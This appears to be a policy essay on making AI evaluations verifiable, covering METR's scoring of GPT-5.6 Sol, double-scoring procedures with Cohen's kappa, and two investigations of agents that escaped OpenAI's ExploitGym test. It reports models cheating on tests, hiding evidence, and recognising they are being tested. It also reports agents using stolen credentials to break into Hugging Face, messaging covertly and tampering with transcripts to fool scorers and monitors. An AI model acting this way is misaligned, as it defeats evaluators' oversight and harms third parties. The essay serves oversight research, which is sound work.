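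Schnabl and colleagues' procedure offers a partial defence. The enclave publishes an attestation when it starts and another when it finishes, so a regulator could count the tests that started but never produced a result. However, the design doesn't protect against someone who blocks the enclave's messages, and in Trask and colleagues' system the party that launches the enclave can switch it off. The regulator could launch the enclave itself, or accept a result only if the tester had registered that run in the log before it began. Even then, the developer could first try the test on its own computers and agree to a certified run only if it liked the score.

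## Which parts of AI testing remain judgement, and how to check them

Secure hardware can prove that a model gave a particular answer, and a log can show whether anyone later removed the test run. Somebody still has to decide whether the answer counts as a success, whether the tester tried hard enough, and how dangerous the result suggests the model is. In June 2026, one such decision could have moved METR's time-horizon estimate for one model from about 11 hours to more than 270.

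### Grading the seven stages

A stage of testing is hard if anyone with the raw results can check it. It is hardenable if a third party could check it once the regulator adds a safeguard such as a hash or a signed record. It is soft if honest people could study the same records and still disagree. Several stages are partly hardenable and partly soft.

| Stage | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Hardenable | Secure hardware can sign a hash of the weights, which the regulator can compare with the version on sale |
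| Task set | Contents hardenable, choice soft | A hash fixes the tasks in advance but can't show that they cover the real dangers |
| Elicitation | Settings hardenable, sufficiency soft | A log can record the prompts and budget, but nobody can prove that a better method would have found nothing more |
| Trajectories | Hardenable | Direct filing, a repeat or an attestation can authenticate them |
| Scoring | Hard for some tasks, soft for others | Anyone can check whether a program runs, but people may disagree about whether the model cheated |
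| Summary figure | Hard once the scores are settled | Anyone can redo the arithmetic |
| Risk conclusion | Soft | It depends on who would use the model, what they already know and which safeguards would hold |

### One set of runs, three estimates

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and tried to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model itself can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the rate falls to 50%.

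METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer.

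The estimate depends on what METR does with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

To see how the same runs can produce such different figures, suppose a model makes 10 attempts at each of four task lengths.

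| Time a person would need | Honest successes | Cheated | Failed | Success rate if cheating is failure | If discarded | If success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls to 50% on tasks of about 10 hours. If the tester discards the cheating runs, the rate falls to 50% at 64 hours, but only two runs of that length remain. If cheating counts as success, the rate never drops below 80%, so the 50% horizon lies beyond the longest task.

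METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. The highest is far outside the range its tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them probably also biases the estimate upwards, because a model has most reason to cheat on tasks it can't solve.

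The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, could be too low or too high. It is too low if a model that cheated would have solved the task honestly had it not found a shortcut. It is too high if METR missed some of the cheating and counted those runs as successes. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

The best rule for scoring cheating depends on what the regulator wants to know. If it wants to know whether a model could do a researcher's job, counting cheating as failure makes sense, because an employer would have no use for faked results. But if it is worried about hacking, a model that breaks into the test's hidden files has shown some hacking ability.

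People can also disagree about which runs were cheating. OpenAI acknowledges that developers often want models to find shortcuts, so it is hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating in training. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes an example from Anthropic. A test expected the model to refuse to change a basic economy flight, because the airline doesn't allow changes to those tickets. Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. Anthropic called this insightful and legitimate, but a scorer who followed the answer key would have marked it wrong.

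METR couldn't rely on the time horizon, so it based its conclusion about risk on the model's scores on other tests, which OpenAI had shared, and on how quickly AI had been improving. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That seems reasonable, but authenticating every run METR made would not have enabled a regulator to verify it.

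### Judgements behind a risk rating

Developers make similar judgements when they rate their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares it with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated as very low. Alignment risk is roughly the risk that a model will act against its developer's intentions. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying tendencies. A regulator could check the capability comparison against test scores. But if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, the same mistake would carry over to Opus 5.

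A rating can also stay the same while the risk rises. Anthropic rated Claude Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low too, though higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. In a separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer, Anthropic described the risk as "very low but not negligible". These ratings may all be right, but a reader who sees only the label can't tell how much the risk would have to grow before Anthropic changed the label.

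Expert opinion matters more as models become too capable for existing tests to measure well. According to dave.engineer, Anthropic could not rule out from test scores that Claude Opus 4.5 needed a higher level of safeguards, so it relied on expert judgement and surveys of its own staff. A regulator can collect the survey answers and confirm that nobody altered them, but the answers are still the opinions of people who work for the developer.

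Biological risk raises the same problem, because GPT-5.5's high scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests can't show how much it would help a novice in a laboratory. Suppose a trajectory shows the model correcting a mistake in a procedure. One biologist might dismiss the correction as textbook knowledge, while another might recognise the step where most beginners fail. A trial with human participants could help settle the disagreement, but perhaps not before the model launches.

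Testers also have to decide when they have tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. A regulator could require them to keep increasing the token budget until the score stops rising. That would make part of the judgement checkable, but a different prompt or tool might still raise the score.

Settings matter just as much in tests of how a model behaves. After some of its models broke out of a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computer systems outside its task. In early experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses in its products. A tester could honestly report either rate. The lower rate is more relevant to ordinary customers, and the higher one to the developer's own research or to anyone who obtains the model without its safeguards.

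Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, the model's written reasoning often showed that it suspected a test. A regulator can verify that text but not how the model would have behaved without the suspicion. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about how it was being tested. OpenAI told METR about misbehaviour during internal use of the model, including attempts to get another copy to hide evidence.

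METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and shared these incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. But it says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't settle whether a model with a clean record is safer or just better at hiding misbehaviour, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

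### How much verified records can settle

This gives a sceptic good reason to doubt that verifiable audits are worth the trouble. A regulator could spend heavily on logs and secure hardware, authenticate every run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and still not know whether its time horizon was 11 hours or 270 hours. On this view, the important decisions come after the steps that can be verified.

The argument for verifiable audits is that records limit what a tester can hide. METR chose to publish all three of its estimates. A less open tester could have reported only 11.3 hours, and without the trajectories nobody outside could have worked out the other two. Outsiders can also use records to check whether a judgement would change a decision. If a regulator delayed every model with an estimated horizon above 8 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed the limit under all three treatments of cheating. With a limit of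 24 hours, the decision would depend entirely on which treatment METR used.

Some findings also need very little judgement, such as Mythos Preview's completed attack on a simulated network. The sceptic's argument is strongest when a tester reports that a model is safe, because that conclusion depends on whether the tester chose the right tasks and tried hard enough.

### A procedure for scoring disputed runs

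A regulator can't remove judgement from scoring, but it can make testers show where they used it. The tester should register what counts as cheating, with examples, before the test begins. It should also list the other rules a reasonable person might apply. The log will record when the tester made any later change.

Two people should then score the trajectories separately. The regulator should appoint at least one of them, because two employees of the same tester could easily agree to be lenient. Each scorer sends the regulator a hash of their labels before seeing the other's, so neither can quietly change a label to match.

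Two scorers will sometimes agree by chance, so the regulator needs a measure that allows for it. Cohen's kappa is 1 when the scorers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as would be expected by chance. Suppose they label 100 trajectories as follows.

| | Second scorer: cheating | Second scorer: not cheating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer: cheating | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| First scorer: not cheating | 10 | 50 | 60 |
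| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. Each calls 40% of the trajectories cheating, so if they had handed out those labels at random, they would both have said "cheating" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and "not cheating" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Chance alone would therefore produce 52% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining 48 points that they achieved:

(0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

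Percentage agreement can be misleading without this correction. Suppose cheating is rarer, and the two scorers each flag 10 trajectories, with no overlap. Their labels would be useless for identifying cheating, but the scorers would still agree on the other 80 of the 100 trajectories. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is −0.11.

The 20 disagreements in the first example can change the test result. Suppose the 100 trajectories are all the apparent successes in 200 attempts, and cheating counts as failure. If one scorer's objection is enough to fail a trajectory, 50 successes remain and the score is 25%. If both scorers have to object, 70 remain and the score is 35%. A regulator with a limit of 30% would need to read the 20 disputed trajectories, but could skip the other 80 unless it doubted the scorers.

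The tester should file both sets of labels, even if the scorers settle their differences. If it filed only the agreed version, the regulator couldn't tell whether a junior scorer had given way to a senior one. Anyone on the team who disagrees with the conclusion should also be able to send a dissent straight to the regulator. As with the nurses' exemptions in Udaipur, someone with nothing to gain from leniency has to be able to overrule the tester.

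Finally, the tester should report the result under every rule on its registered list. METR's three estimates are a good model. The list has to be short, or a tester could hide an alarming figure among 20 reassuring ones.

A high kappa doesn't prove that the scorers are right. Two biologists with the same training may miss the same things, and two colluding scorers can agree on every label.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face incident

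In 2026, two teams had a chance to interpret many of the same records from a serious incident. In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to attack software through a particular security flaw. AI agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report in August. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a joint report the same day (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

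| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to late July 2026 | Mainly 7 to 13 July |
| Agents' records | Its own test runs and training runs | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning |
| Messages between agents | Its own servers | A copy containing more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Other sources | Security alerts, outside advisers and contact with Hugging Face | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
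| Limits | It was investigating itself | Six days on site, no direct access to servers, and OpenAI could redact non-public information |

The two reports agree on the main events. From 8 July, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Both reports name impossible tasks as a cause. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

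This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Wijk and colleagues got most of their data from OpenAI. Hugging Face's records were a more independent check. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found, and had found the address of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation.

The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers and may not have considered this cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

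Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 got both labels. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that the two motives were often hard to separate and that they didn't check the labels carefully.

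The difference affects what a regulator should do. If the agents were trying to get answers, better protection for answer keys might be enough. If they were studying the scorer, similar agents might try to distort the results of any automatically scored test. OpenAI and the investigators could narrow the disagreement by writing down what counts as a main motive, labelling the same 100 transcripts separately and publishing the kappa (their agreement corrected for chance).

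The agents' beliefs about the test also affected what they did. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the secret text that would prove a successful attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted that text. But the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and thought the scorer would also check their transcripts, so they spent days trying to make a false solution look genuine.

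Some of them learned to alter those transcripts by replacing part of the system that ran their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, though all the cases they saw were small trials. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs were separate copies. A regulator with both sets of files could settle this by comparing them, but could not settle the question of motive that way.

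The tampering also shows that a trajectory can be false even if the tester is honest, so the recorder has to run somewhere the model can't reach.

Wijk and colleagues learned of the successful tampering only after they received more complete records. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They identified 15 messages about the attack in a random sample but could trace only three to their senders. OpenAI confirmed that the set was incomplete and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. They could then trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that sent them. Tracing messages to their senders is a simple check that anyone could repeat, and it improved the evidence behind all their later judgements.

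The investigators had the records but couldn't read all of them. A person would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of 2 million tokens, so reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take about 130,000 hours, or decades of full-time work. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents powered by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and used about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI.

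These AI readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change with an innocent description. The first AI reader did not say clearly that this was deceptive. A second then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change. Two copies of the same model are therefore a poor substitute for two independent scorers. People should also read a random sample of whatever the AI readers pass over.

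One of the investigators later published a more pointed view on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She called the incident a major warning shot and said she was not speaking for her colleagues or employer. A regulator would benefit from receiving separate opinions like this along with the joint report.

### What a colluding tester could still shade

Double scoring limits how far a tester can move a result without anyone noticing. Suppose the first scorer in the earlier example takes a bribe and labels 20 more honest successes as cheating. By her count, the model's score falls from 30% to 20%. But the scorers now agree on only 60 trajectories, and kappa drops from 0.58 to 0.23. The regulator would see the gap and could read the disputed trajectories. If she changed only three or four labels, though, the difference would look like ordinary disagreement.

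A tester can do more by influencing what happens before scoring. Under METR's usual rule, a model that cheats more gets a lower score. A colluding tester could therefore word the tasks to tempt the model to cheat, then fail it for cheating. Every trajectory would be genuine, and two honest scorers would agree on the labels. Reporting the score under each rule would expose a large effect of this kind, because the scores would differ widely, but it would not show whether the tester chose easy tasks or stopped elicitation too early.

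The wording of the conclusion is even easier to slant. A tester could mention the model's failures before its successes, or describe a doubled risk as "still very low". Regulators can ask testers to define each rating in advance and state whether the risk has risen since the last model. Paying testers for alarming conclusions wouldn't remove the remaining slant, because these conclusions are soft information, which testers could invent.

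Even honest testers may soften their wording to stay on good terms with a developer. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they wanted companies to keep inviting outside investigators. They acknowledge that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company contained more than 100. A regulator should receive the private version before the developer comments on it.

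METR says it did not change the conclusions or tone of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation after OpenAI reviewed it. But it also discloses that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions that relied on non-public information, and therefore advises the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A regulator can check some judgements later by asking testers for predictions. A tester that considers its elicitation sufficient could estimate the chance that another team will get a much higher score within six months. If it gives a 5% chance in each of 20 tests, another team should get a much higher score in about one of them. If that happens in six, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, though the tester could be overconfident rather than corrupt. A regulator that sees only a few tests a year from each tester might wait several years for enough results, and by then the models would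 already be in use.
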